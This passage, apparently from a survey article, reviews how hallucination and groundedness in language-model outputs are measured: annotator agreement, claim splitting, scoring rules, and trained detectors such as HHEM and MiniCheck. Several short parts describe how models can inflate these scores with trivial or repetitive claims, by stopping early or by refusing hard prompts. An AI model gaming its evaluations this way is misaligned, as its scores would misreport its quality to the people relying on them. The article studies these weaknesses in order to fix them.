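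However, a grader's errors may not be independent of the annotators' errors. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the annotators, such as overlooking the added year in the Booker summary, is scored as correct on those claims. If a claim is truly ambiguous, neither verdict is wrong, so a grader's accuracy on it means little.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that annotators found every error. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses from six models answering questions, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. Two annotators independently marked the ungrounded spans in each response, and a third person reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The annotators classed each span as a conflict with the source or as baseless information, and as evident or subtle. For example, when a recipe listed onions and the response specified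 "cooked onions", they marked a subtle baseless addition.

The two annotators agreed on 91.8 percent of responses and 78.8 percent of spans. About 43 percent of the responses contain a hallucination, so two people who randomly labeled 43 percent of responses as hallucinated would agree on about 51 percent of all responses. Corrected for chance, 91.8 percent agreement is about 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is very good.

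Yet the labels seem to have missed a lot. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that relabelling 408 of the responses raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. For a wider relabelling, they had a language model flag 1,546 responses where it disagreed with the original labels, and two of the authors reviewed each one. They report "1.68× more hallucination cases" than in the original labels. Some of the increase may come from stricter rules rather than missed errors. Yu and colleagues also used the new labels to test their own grader, so relabelling by people with no grader to test would be better evidence.

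### How doubtful labels change which grader looks best

Seo and colleagues took 1,749 claims, each with a document, from 14 benchmarks and asked four language models whether the document supported the claim. If at least one model disagreed with the human label, another language model assessed the dissenting model's reasoning in three separate checks. Two of the researchers then reviewed each of the 344 cases that passed all three. They judged that the original label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and 159 were ambiguous. The two reviewers initially agreed on only 52.4 percent of cases, and the team then went back over many of the disputes.

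Missing or indirect context caused 38 percent of the ambiguous cases. In one, the document discussed a photographer named Richardson, but the claim called him Terry Richardson. Unclear language caused another 30 percent, background knowledge 20 percent and numbers 10 percent.

Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous cases and compared nine graders. MiniCheck, a small trained detector, fell from second place to fifth even though its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, because three larger language models improved more. One of them, OpenAI's o1, rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

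The method probably explains part of MiniCheck's fall. The reviewers saw only cases where a language model's answer differed from the label, so their corrections could only move labels towards a model's answer. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models that flagged cases from the comparison, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may well grade claims similarly. The reviewers also read the model's reasoning before deciding, which could have influenced them. The study is good evidence that doubtful labels can change which grader looks best, but weaker evidence that MiniCheck should rank fifth. Seo and colleagues also warn against concluding that 16 percent of the labels in the original benchmarks are wrong or ambiguous, because they had already filtered out many unclear claims and balanced the labels.

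### What to do about disagreement

Adjudication, in which annotators or experts settle on a single label, works well for mistakes. An annotator who overlooked a sentence in a long document will usually change their mind after seeing it. Adjudication works less well when people interpret a claim differently, because the final label hides the disagreement. *VeriTrail* (2025) reviewed claims on which its annotators disagreed and found both mistakes and reasonable differences of interpretation. Alpha fell to 0.38 for claims where at least one annotator had reported being uncertain, so asking annotators how sure they are is an easy way to find difficult claims.

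Graded labels preserve some of the annotators' doubt. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous* (2025), linguists judged whether sentences in summaries were ambiguous, and two experts made the final decisions. Agreement was about 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. People can therefore agree fairly well that a sentence is ambiguous, at least when experts settle disputes.

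Ding and colleagues define their intermediate labels more precisely than FaithBench does. A sentence is "Out-Dependent" when the source alone does not entail it, but the source and outside knowledge together do. Annotators must cite a web page that supplies the missing knowledge. About 9 percent of sentences got this label, while under 1 percent were "Ambiguous", meaning that different readings lead to different labels. The "Out-Dependent" definition is easier to apply than asking whether a reader would welcome an addition, but annotators must still judge what counts as outside knowledge. For example, Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of the language, and knowing that June is in summer is arguably part of knowing what "summer" means.

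Researchers can also set unclear sentences aside. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator relabelled samples from four benchmarks and could mark a sentence as unclear or as a fragment. The researchers dropped between 2 and 11 percent of sentences from three of the samples, but 54 percent from the fourth. Excluding fragments that contain no claim makes sense, but the score for the fourth sample then covers less than half of its sentences.

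Reporting both a strict and a lenient rate shows how much the result depends on borderline cases. On FaithBench, GPT-4o's rate is 40 percent if only unwanted summaries count as hallucinated and 67 percent if questionable and benign ones count too. The gap is wider for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 48 and 83 percent, because 21 percent of its summaries contain benign additions and nothing worse.

RAGTruth's extra tags allow a similar comparison. Niu and colleagues tagged 13.5 percent of the ungrounded spans as possibly true, and another 11.5 percent as cases where the model had treated an empty field in the data as a "no", for example by writing that a restaurant had no outdoor seating when the field was blank. For GPT-4's descriptions of businesses, excluding the empty-field cases cuts the number of ungrounded spans from 354 to 145. Any comparison that includes GPT-4 therefore depends heavily on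 whether treating an empty field as a "no" counts as ungrounded.

The individual votes are the fullest record of annotator disagreement. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* notes that benchmarks from SemEval, a series of shared tasks in language processing, include the individual labels of five annotators. If three of the five think that June supports "summer", the votes show that the decision was close, which a majority label of "grounded" would hide. Collecting five votes costs more than collecting two, and some minority votes will be mistakes. Benchmark creators could let annotators correct these mistakes and then publish the resulting votes, so that users could calculate a strict or a lenient rate themselves.

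## From claims to a score: splitting, adding up and excluding evasive responses

Two graders can agree about every claim in a response and still give it different scores. Most responses contain several claims, so a test's designer has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and how much a single ungrounded claim should lower the score. The designer also needs a separate rule for responses that make hardly any claims.

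### Splitting, checking and adding up

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) scored biographies one claim at a time. They asked three systems to write about 183 people and compared the results with Wikipedia. The systems did not receive the Wikipedia pages, so this tested factual accuracy against one reference text, but the method works the same way with a source document.

They call each claim an atomic fact. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 of these on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, apply the same idea to answers based on retrieved documents, and use a language model for every step. For the bridge summary (the council approved the repair in March, and the work will cost £2.4 million, take a year and start in summer), the steps are:

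1. Split the response. The model receives the user's question and the answer, and writes one or more statements for each sentence. The summary is a single sentence, but it yields four statements.
2. Make each statement readable alone. "Take a year" becomes "The bridge repair will take a year". Ragas leaves this to the splitting prompt, while some later methods have a separate prompt for it.
3. Check each statement. The model receives the source and the list of statements, explains each verdict briefly and answers yes or no.
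4. Add up. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

If June counts as summer, the notice supports two of the four claims, so the score is 2/4, or 50 percent.

To score a whole model, Min and colleagues calculate this share for each response and then average over the prompts that the model answered:

- *f*(*y*) = supported facts in response *y* / all facts in *y*
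- FActScore = average of *f*(*y*) over all answered prompts

Every response has equal weight, regardless of its length. For example, a model might write one response with two claims, one of them ungrounded, and another with 18 claims, all grounded. The average share of grounded claims per response is then 75 percent, although 95 percent of all the claims are grounded.

Every claim within a response also has equal weight, so a wrong price for the bridge lowers the score as much as a wrong weekday for the vote. Min and colleagues list this as an assumption. They also assume that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a fact, and that the reference does not contradict or repeat itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates all three assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy these assumptions fairly well, but a claim such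 as "the work will start in summer" does not.

Min and colleagues also automated the checking. Their best automated versions came within 2 points of the human scores, but which version came closest depended on the system that wrote the biographies. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, so its scores tended to be too high. A weaker checker often came closer to the right score because its errors ran in both directions and partly cancelled out.

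Es and colleagues tested Ragas with questions about 50 recent Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question once with the page and once without, and annotators picked the more faithful answer. Ragas picked the same answer 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent when ChatGPT scored each answer out of ten. This was a fairly easy test, because an answer written without the page will often contain several unsupported claims, and a single one is harder to find. *ragR* (2026) reimplements the scoring in the programming language R and compares the results with two annotators' judgments on three document collections. It reports general agreement, but larger discrepancies in identifying unsupported statements.

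### How splitting changes the score

The number of claims in a response depends on who or what splits it. If a splitter divides the bridge summary's first claim into "The council approved the repair" and "The approval came in March", the score rises from 2/4 (50 percent) to 3/5 (60 percent), even though the summary contains the same two errors. If the splitter also lists "There is a bridge" and "The bridge will be repaired", the score rises to 5/7 (71 percent).

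Published methods differ by about this much. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which different splitting methods produced averages of 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography. If a biography had two ungrounded claims under both the lowest-count and highest-count methods, its ungrounded share would be 9.9 percent with 20.2 claims and 6.1 percent with 32.9.

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model could exploit the way claims are counted. From a sentence about Michael Collins, a splitter might extract that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he was a pilot, so one fact counts four times. Jiang and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, to write trivial biographies and another to repeat easy facts. They also built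 a filter that gives priority to claims a reader could not guess from obvious facts (such as that the person exists) and drops any claim that another selected claim entails.

| Biographies from Mistral 7B | FActScore | FActScore after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

In another experiment, they took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported facts false, and added trivial sentences. With enough trivial sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals. The filter prevented this, but a filtered score no longer measures support alone. In a related method, filtering lowered the score of ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4 to 71.3 percent, so filtered and unfiltered scores are not comparable.

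Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. In Gunjal and Durrett's main example, a response about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal at the European Athletics Championships. Once the claim is separated from the response, even with her name in place of "she", a passage about a different Ann Jansson may appear to support it. This can also happen within one document. If the council's notice covered two bridges, "the repair will cost £2.1 million" could appear to be supported by the cost of repairing the wrong bridge.

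Adding context causes the opposite error. "The album was released in 2018" might become "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". A source that confirms the date but does not mention that the album is a compilation supports the original statement but not the expanded one. Gunjal and Durrett generated documents that left out such added details, then checked whether claims that had passed now failed. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4 percent of claims failed, compared with 3.9 percent with a more restrictive one. They judged that 72.5 and 43.8 percent of these failed claims, respectively, contained too much context, or about 10 and 2 percent of all claims. Because they designed the documents to expose the problem, real sources would probably cause fewer such failures. Their remedy is to add only what identifies the subject, such as "the Swedish footballer", and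 not her birth date and club.

A splitter may even add claims that are not in the summary. It could turn "the work will cost £2.4 million" into "the council will pay £2.4 million", though the summary does not mention who pays. The summary would then lose marks for a claim it does not contain. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by testing whether the original sentence entails each extracted claim.

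Leaving a sentence whole has its own risks. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that graders often passed compound claims on partial evidence. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the likely reason: when evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim, that support can outweigh a contradiction of the third. Its remedy is to judge the parts separately and reject the whole claim if the evidence refutes any part. (Elsewhere the paper describes the rule as a majority vote, which would bring the original problem back.)

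Whether splitting improves grading overall is unclear. Hu, Long and Wang (2025), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, note that some studies found gains and others losses, and describe a trade-off between the accuracy that splitting adds and the noise it introduces. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into two to four facts hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on smaller graders, while multiplying the cost by two to four. The paper advises against splitting until it has a clear benefit. The effect may depend largely on the evidence supplied with each part of a claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that balanced accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one fact-checking dataset when each part had its own matching evidence. Giving every part the same evidence made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered balanced accuracy by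 5.2 points on another.

### When one ungrounded claim fails the response

FACTS Grounding fails a response for a single ungrounded claim instead of reporting the share of supported claims, and the two rules can rank models in opposite orders. In this invented example, two models each write ten responses of ten claims:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ungrounded claims are | one in each of five responses | five in each of two responses |
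| Ungrounded claims in total | 5 | 10 |
| Supported claims | 95% | 90% |
| Responses that fail | 50% | 20% |

Model A has a higher share of supported claims, but Model B has a higher share of responses that pass. Someone who has to use each response as it stands should probably prefer Model B, because eight of its ten responses need no correction. The other two are half wrong, which a reader is also more likely to notice than one error among nine good claims. Someone who will check every claim anyway has less to correct with Model A.

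Min and colleagues object that the strict rule ignores partial support. It gives zero both to a biography with two-thirds of its facts supported and to one with a tenth supported. The rule also penalises longer responses. If each claim independently has probability *p* of being ungrounded, a response with *n* claims fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 5 percent, the probability of failing is 23 percent for a response with five claims, 40 percent for ten and 64 percent for twenty.

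Averaging over claims has the opposite fault of making bad responses look good. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used GPT-4o and a method adapted from Ragas to score human-labelled summaries from RAGTruth. The 185 summaries with a known hallucination averaged 0.81, while the 651 clean ones averaged 0.97. The median for the hallucinated summaries was 0.83, equivalent to one unsupported claim in six. The average score across all 836 summaries was 0.93, although 22 percent of them contained a hallucination according to the human labels.

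The scores still separate the two groups fairly well. At least three-quarters of the hallucinated summaries scored 0.88 or lower, and at least three-quarters of the clean ones scored a perfect 1. A cut-off of 0.9, which Lakara and colleagues use in another experiment, would sort most summaries correctly. But at least one summary with a known hallucination scored 1, and at least one clean summary scored only 0.5.

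### Grading claims or whole summaries

A grader can also judge a whole summary in one pass instead of claim by claim. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran seven trained detectors both ways on four sets of human-labelled summaries, using a language model to split the summaries into claims. The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, for four of the detectors. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published results.

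| Detector | FaithBench, by claim | FaithBench, whole | Other three sets, by claim | Other three sets, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 66.7 | 52.6 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| AlignScore-large | 62.8 | 50.3 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa-L | 61.6 | 55.0 | 71.3 | 65.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 60.1 | 55.7 | 74.8 | 79.4 |

HHEM-2.1-Open, Vectara's detector, did much better with splitting on FaithBench but better without it on the other three sets. The way FaithBench's articles were selected may explain part of this gain. HHEM was one of the graders whose disagreements determined which articles were included, so the dataset is unusually hard for it when it grades whole summaries. Selection cannot explain all of the benefit of splitting on FaithBench, though, because the five detectors that played no part in choosing the articles also gained between 4.4 and 12.5 points.

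Across all four sets, Bespoke-MiniCheck, the largest version of MiniCheck in the test, averaged 71.2 percent when it checked summaries claim by claim and 73.5 percent when it checked them whole. GPT-4o also did better on whole summaries, averaging 76.6 and 77.4 percent with two prompts, against 73.0 percent when it checked lists of claims. The prompts were also worded differently, so splitting summaries into claims may not be the cause of the lower score.

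Splitting a summary into claims probably makes false alarms more common, because the grader has more chances to raise one. A grader that is very accurate on single claims can therefore be poor at identifying fully grounded summaries. For example, if a grader wrongly flags 5 percent of grounded claims and one flag fails the summary, it will fail about 40 percent of fully grounded summaries with ten claims.

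### Why evasive responses score well

None of these methods measures how useful a response is. A summary of the council's notice that said only "The notice is about a bridge" would score 100 percent, and so would a copy of the whole notice. A refusal contains no claims, so its share of supported claims is 0/0, which is undefined. Under the strict rule, it passes because it contains nothing ungrounded.

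Shorter responses also tend to score higher. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were much less accurate than those near the beginning, so a model could raise its score by stopping early. Lakara and colleagues found that faithfulness fell as summaries got longer.

Scores can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2 percent of the biographies, and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, declined 0.5 percent. Min and colleagues leave refusals out of the average, which gives ChatGPT 58.3 percent and InstructGPT 42.5 percent. If refusals counted as zero, the scores would be 50.0 and 42.3 percent, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink from 15.8 points to 7.7. Counting refusals as zero seems too harsh, since declining to write about an obscure person is better than inventing facts about them. But leaving them out lets a model improve its score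 by answering only the easy prompts.

Models with equal scores can also provide very different amounts of information. Two small open models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40 percent. Alpaca's biographies had 17 facts on average and Vicuna's had 46, so a typical Vicuna biography contained about 18 supported facts and 27 unsupported ones, compared with 7 and 10 for Alpaca.

### The FACTS eligibility check

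FACTS Grounding tries to keep evasive responses from earning credit. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model answers, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The response is fully grounded but gives no reasons.

Three language models judge whether each response sufficiently addresses the request. If all three decide it does not, the response counts as inaccurate, even if the grounding graders found it grounded. Jacovi and colleagues report that this lowered scores by 1 to 5 percent, though the models' published averages fell by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. The check also swapped the top two models, with Gemini 1.5 Flash falling from 85.8 to 82.9 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 85.6 to 83.6. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend nearly two points either way, so neither order is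 statistically reliable.

The judges agreed only weakly with human labels. On a test set of 450 responses, their macro-F1 was between 55 and 61 with the selected prompts. Their accuracy was 67 to 70 percent, but the published error rates imply that always choosing the most common class would have been right 67 percent of the time.

Jacovi and colleagues do not say which class was smaller, but it was probably the ineligible responses. If it had been the eligible ones, the error rates imply that all three judges would have rejected at least 17 percent of them, which is hard to reconcile with such small drops on the leaderboard. If the ineligible class was smaller, GPT-4o recognised only 19 percent of the ineligible responses. Since all three judges must agree, the combined check would catch at most 19 percent.

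Jacovi and colleagues chose the consensus rule to remove only the worst responses and keep the benchmark focused on grounding. The rule avoids penalising many good responses. But the selected prompts give the judges the request without the document, so the judges cannot tell whether a response left out something important. Adding the document lowered their macro-F1.

### Measuring coverage, answer rates and copying

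Measuring coverage directly would be better, but someone has to decide what a good response should contain. *The FACTS Leaderboard* measures coverage this way in its test on image questions. Human annotators list the essential facts for each question, and a grader checks separately whether the response covers them and whether it contradicts anything. A response must pass both checks to count as accurate. Gemini 3 Pro passed the coverage check more often than GPT-5 (68.4 against 59.9 percent) but the contradiction check less often (57.3 against 64.7 percent). Their overall accuracy was similar, at 46.1 and 44.1 percent. A version for documents would also need to check for claims that the source doesn't mention.

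Lakara and colleagues instead average faithfulness with a completeness mark from GPT-4o. This can reverse a ranking. An untuned 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on faithfulness than a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter one (0.95 against 0.93) but lower on the balanced score (0.80 against 0.82), because its summaries were less complete. However, averaging allows high faithfulness to offset low completeness. The published figures are consistent with a completeness mark from 1 to 5 that is divided by 5, so a summary with the lowest mark and no unsupported claims would still get 0.6. Requiring a minimum level of coverage, as the image test does, avoids this.

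Ragas has a separate score for relevance, which does not need a list of essential facts. A language model reads the answer and writes questions that the answer might be responding to, and the score is the average similarity between those questions and the user's. Given the answer "The notice is about a bridge", the model would probably write "What is the notice about?", which is a poor match for a question about the cost. The relevance score agreed with annotators' preferences 78 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the faithfulness score.

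Answer rates are easier to report. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the share of refusals and the average number of facts alongside the main score. Vectara's leaderboard tracks refusals by counting responses of five words or fewer, a simple rule that would miss "I'm sorry, but I can't summarise this article." On their newer leaderboard, Tamber and colleagues use a language model to flag invalid responses, but count them as hallucinated. This stops a model from improving its score by refusing, but readers can't tell from the combined rate whether a model invents facts or fails to produce summaries.

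To detect copying, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, measure the share of a summary's words that also appear in the source. For BART, an older summarisation model, it was about 97 percent on two sets of 50 news articles. The human-written summaries overlapped by 61 percent on one set and 83 percent on the other. Katwe and colleagues then compare the proportions of new words in the model's summary and the human one:

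abstraction ratio = (1 − model's overlap)³ / (1 − human's overlap)³

A ratio near 0 means the model copied far more than the human writer did, which is useful to know when a model has a very low hallucination rate. Katwe and colleagues also treat a high ratio as a sign of hallucination risk and a low one as a sign of safety, without testing either against human labels. New words are often paraphrase, and one wrong figure in an otherwise copied summary would barely change the ratio, as is also true of ROUGE.

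## Trained detectors and the surface features they respond to

Checking a summary claim by claim with a large language model can take dozens of calls to that model. Trained detectors, which are small models trained for this task, need less computation. Most return a score between 0 and 1 with no explanation, and to get a verdict, users have to choose a cut-off below which a response counts as ungrounded.

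### How detectors compute a score

Some early methods combined models built for other tasks. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) checks a summary against its source by comparing their answers to the same questions. For each name and noun in the summary, one model writes a question whose answer is that word or phrase. A second model then answers the question from the source. For the bridge summary, the first model might turn "£2.4 million" into the question "How much will the work cost?", which the second would answer from the notice with "£2.1 million". The summary's precision is the average F1 overlap between the words in each pair of answers.

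Word overlap is a crude way to compare answers. The two prices are two words each and share the word "million", so the wrong price still gets an F1 of 0.5. "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" name the same organisation but share no words, so they get 0.

QuestEval also measures recall by generating questions about the source and checking whether the summary answers the important ones. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This combines faithfulness with coverage, so a short summary can score badly even if it is fully grounded. On one set of news summaries, precision alone correlated at 0.465 with experts' ratings of consistency, compared with 0.42 for the combined score.

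*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses entailment directly. Earlier researchers had tried this with little success, and one test found an accuracy of 52 percent. Laban and colleagues attribute the poor results to a mismatch in length, since entailment models are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences rather than whole documents and summaries. In their example, a model given a whole document and a whole summary assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

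Their remedy is to split both texts into sentences and score every pair. If *E*ᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence *i* entails response sentence *j*, and the response has *N* sentences, the simpler version of SummaC computes:

score = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

Each response sentence gets the score of the source sentence that best supports it, and the response's score is the average of these. In the example, the three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The last sentence's low score now shows where the problem is.

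This method can miss support that is spread over two source sentences. If the council's notice mentioned the vote in one sentence and the date of the meeting in another, neither sentence alone would entail that the council approved the repair in March. The simpler version also relies on the single best match, which the entailment model may have scored wrongly. A second version, SummaC-Conv, counts how many source sentences fall into each of 50 score bands and learns to turn those counts into a score. Its balanced accuracy across six datasets was 74.4 percent, compared with 72.1 for the simpler version and 69.4 for QuestEval, with a cut-off tuned for each dataset.

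AlignScore also scores each response sentence by its best match in the source, then averages the scores. It compares each sentence with source chunks of about 350 tokens, so each comparison covers several source sentences (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). Its developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase.

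*MiniCheck* needed far fewer examples, because its researchers had GPT-4 write difficult ones. One of their two methods starts from a claim, such as "The council approved the repair in March", and works as follows:

1. A language model splits the claim into facts. (This claim might count as one.)
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when combined, such as "The council approved the repair at its spring meeting" and "The spring meeting took place on 4 March".
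3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes both sentences. The document and the claim become a supported example.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one of the sentences left out. If the fact no longer follows, this becomes an unsupported example.

The other method starts from a real document. GPT-4 summarises part of it, and the researchers delete one sentence at a time and check which facts in the summary still follow. Both methods produce documents that look similar but differ in what they support, so a model can't learn to label them from word overlap alone. The researchers combined 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. Because GPT-4 also did some of the checking, its mistakes could be in the labels.

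Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), gives a score from 0 to 1, and Vectara treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. Vectara built the first version by further training an entailment model on texts labelled for factual consistency. That version gave "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg" a score of about 0.003 when the source was "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny", even though the two sentences use the same words. But it gave 0.61 to "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub" when the source was "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink". Although the man's drink may not have been alcoholic, this sentence passes at the 0.5 cut-off and would fail only at a higher one, such as 0.65.

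### Cost, speed and repeatability

The main advantage of trained detectors is their low cost. *MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. In 2024, grading the collection's 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the largest of the original MiniCheck models and $107 with GPT-4. Balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7 percent for the MiniCheck model and 75.3 percent for GPT-4.

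Detectors also vary in speed. On the same hardware, SummaC-Conv processed 433 documents a minute, while QuestEval processed 23 because it generates and answers many questions. Vectara reports that HHEM-2.1-Open, a later version that anyone can download, needs less than 600 megabytes of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds to check 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor. Speed matters for a leaderboard like Vectara's, where every model summarises more than 7,700 articles.

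A downloaded detector should also give the same text the same score every time, since its weights don't change and it doesn't choose words at random. So other researchers can repeat a published test exactly, which may be impossible if a company has changed or withdrawn the language model that did the grading. Vectara's leaderboard loses part of this advantage because it uses HHEM-2.3, a commercial version that outsiders can use only through the company's service.

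### Accuracy on different datasets

Detectors performed unevenly in the study by Tamber and colleagues. The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, for grading whole summaries, with claim-by-claim results in brackets. The AggreFact summaries used here come from models that predate ChatGPT, while those in RAGTruth and FaithBench come from newer models. The TofuEval summaries are of meetings.

| Detector (parameters) | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
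|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open (184 million) | 78.9 (76.0) | 53.4 (66.2) | 56.5 (54.4) | 50.5 (59.3) |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million) | 76.6 (73.2) | 64.4 (67.7) | 69.4 (60.9) | 52.6 (66.7) |
| AlignScore-large (355 million) | 72.7 (73.9) | 52.8 (67.9) | 57.4 (56.1) | 50.3 (62.8) |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa-L (355 million) | 74.2 (75.7) | 66.3 (70.5) | 54.4 (67.6) | 55.0 (61.6) |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | 79.9 (74.3) | 79.4 (73.3) | 78.8 (76.9) | 55.7 (60.1) |
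| TrueTeacher (11 billion) | 77.6 (71.8) | 61.6 (56.5) | 57.4 (58.5) | 53.3 (59.8) |

On whole summaries, every detector does reasonably well on AggreFact, but only Bespoke-MiniCheck does about as well on RAGTruth and TofuEval. HHEM-1.0-Open is second on AggreFact but barely better than guessing on RAGTruth, so a good score on older models' errors is weak evidence that a detector will catch newer models' errors. All six detectors are close to guessing on FaithBench, though FaithBench deliberately selected summaries that graders disagreed about. Larger detectors don't always score higher. TrueTeacher is 100 times larger than HHEM-2.1-Open but averages 62.5 percent on whole summaries, compared with 65.8 percent for HHEM-2.1-Open.

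HHEM-2.1-Open had an advantage on RAGTruth because Vectara used the dataset's training portion to build it, but it still missed most of the hallucinated summaries. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* groups the RAGTruth summaries by source length. HHEM-2.1-Open caught at most 37.7 percent of the hallucinated summaries in any group, while HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8 percent in every group. HHEM-2.1-Open's median score for hallucinated summaries was at least 0.643, well above the 0.5 cut-off. An independent comparison would be better evidence, since Vectara sells HHEM-2.3, but results for the open version may not hold for the commercial one.

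In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer any yes-or-no question with a probability instead of writing text. They are more general than trained detectors but can also detect ungrounded claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in mid-November. The best, nimble-v4-max, had an average balanced accuracy of 79.5 percent.

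Detector scores have risen modestly since 2024. The leaderboard now has 11 datasets. On the ten that *MiniCheck* used, nimble-v4-max averages about 78.4 percent, under four points more than the largest original MiniCheck model. On the dataset based on CNN articles, it scores slightly lower than that model, at 67.6 percent against 69.9. On ExpertQA, whose questions experts wrote, GPT-4 scored 59.2 percent in 2024, and the leaders now score about 60. The claims in ExpertQA may be very hard to check, or many of its human labels may be doubtful.

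Hobbs and Hinson tested their own company's system, which combines two decision models with a general language model. It scored 79.51 percent, too close to nimble-v4-max's score to call either better, and 76.5 percent on the CNN dataset. On its own, each decision model passed about 89 percent of supported claims and caught about 67 percent of unsupported ones.

A decision model's results also depend on the question it is given. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested one of the five leaders, Jev, on RAGTruth. With a general question, Jev ranked a random hallucinated response as more suspect than a random clean one 78.8 percent of the time. With a question specifically about faithfulness, this rose to 88 percent.

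### Easy and hard cases

A detector can perform respectably on average while doing little more than measuring how similar two texts look. Wang and colleagues give two examples from AlignScore. When a source said that mountains reach "about 2,000 ft", AlignScore gave a matching claim 0.98, but removing the comma from the claim's "2,000" cut the score to 0.02. Changing "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in another claim lowered its score only from 0.99 to 0.97. After Wang and colleagues retrained the detector on cleaner data with added variations in names and numbers, it scored the claim without the comma at 0.86 and the misspelt one at 0.44.

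In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) looked for such weaknesses more systematically, testing QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (a detector that answers yes-or-no questions about a text) and a grading prompt for GPT-4o-mini.

They first trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features only. These were shared word pairs, shared names, the similarity of sentences, the share of new words and sentences, and how much shorter the summary was than the source. They then sorted a separate set of summaries by how well the classifier did:

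- **Easy:** it was right, with a confidence in the top 80 percent.
- **Medium:** it was right with less confidence, or wrong with a confidence in the bottom 20 percent.
- **Hard:** it was wrong with more confidence than that.

All six graders did best on the easy cases and clearly worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv also dropped sharply on medium cases, while the others declined less. Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that graders may rely on superficial cues. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found a similar problem in TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true. Six features, including length, hedging and the number of negations, predicted its labels with 68.9 percent accuracy.

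Part of the drop on hard cases probably comes from how the cases were sorted. Suppose 40 of 1,000 human labels are wrong, and the classifier identifies the true status of a summary 80 percent of the time. It will then disagree with 224 labels, of which 32, or 14 percent, are wrong. Among the 776 labels it agrees with, only 8, or 1 percent, are wrong. Even a perfect grader would therefore appear to do worse on the hard cases. Word overlap is also weak but real evidence that the source supports a summary, so a grader that gave it some weight would do worse on cases where it misleads. The result fits the theory that detectors rely on surface features, but doesn't show how much.

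### Corrections, harmless edits and filler

A more direct test is to change a summary and measure how its score changes. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries whose errors people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model make edits that should not affect faithfulness, such as paraphrasing, reordering sentences or replacing words with synonyms. A good grader's score should rise after the corrections and barely change after the harmless edits.

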